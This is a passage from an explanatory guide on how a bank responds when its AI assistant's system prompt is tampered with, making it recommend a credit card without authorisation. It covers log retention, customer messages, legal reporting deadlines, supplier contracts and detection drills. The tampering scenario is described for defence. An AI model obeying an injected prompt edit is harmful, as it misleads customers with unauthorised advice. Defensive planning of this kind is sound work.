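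Altering weights in memory adds no new digest to the log, so the bank would have to review the answers given since the last check that passed. For drift without a known cause, it might have to go back weeks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests, as a starting point, keeping records of administrative and security events for at least a year and background records for 90 days. If the bank deletes the text of answers after 90 days, it may be unable to tell customers exactly what an older fault affected.

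Faulty answers may also have spread beyond the original conversations. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to track which user inputs enter training data. The bank should remove the affected conversations from any future training set and clear stored answers its software might reuse.

A message to customers should give the dates, the subject of the wrong answers and what customers can do about them. For example, the bank could tell customers who asked about travel that the assistant's recommendation of the Gold card was unauthorised, and let anyone who applied for the card cancel without charge. A general statement that "some users may have experienced reduced quality" would not help those customers decide what to do. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preparing message templates in advance, which saves time while the organisation is still gathering facts.

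### Legal duties to report incidents

Several laws may require the bank to report an incident, depending on its effects. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the EU's GDPR for personal data breaches, NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for financial institutions. For the US, it lists a 2022 law on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA), separate rules for financial and health data, and breach notification laws in all 50 states. It advises firms to consult lawyers because the requirements differ so much.

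Some reporting deadlines are short. As adopted, the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. DORA's detailed rules require a firm to send a first notice of a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The Gold card edit exposed no personal data and affected about 200 answers, so it might not meet either threshold. But an intruder who could edit the prompt might also have read customers' conversations, and the bank would have to investigate that quickly.

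In its original wording, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a person's health or a breach of fundamental rights, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed, which presumably delays this duty in practice too.

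Firms can also share information voluntarily. CISA has published a playbook for cooperation between government and industry on AI security incidents, which it refined in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

A firm that rents its model depends on the supplier to report many kinds of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI holds suppliers responsible for securing the servers that run the model, and customers responsible for detecting incidents and for their own prompts and filters. A customer can't directly detect a break-in at the supplier, so its contract should state how soon the supplier must report one and which records it must provide.

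### Rehearsing the response

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter and practising technical tasks such as log analysis and recovery. The bank can also test the whole path from server to analyst by having an engineer add a harmless sentence, without a ticket, to the prompt on a test server connected to the real SIEM. A colleague measures how long it takes for someone to call. It can also switch off one server's logging and see whether anyone notices. At least one of these tests should take place at night, when fewer people are on duty.
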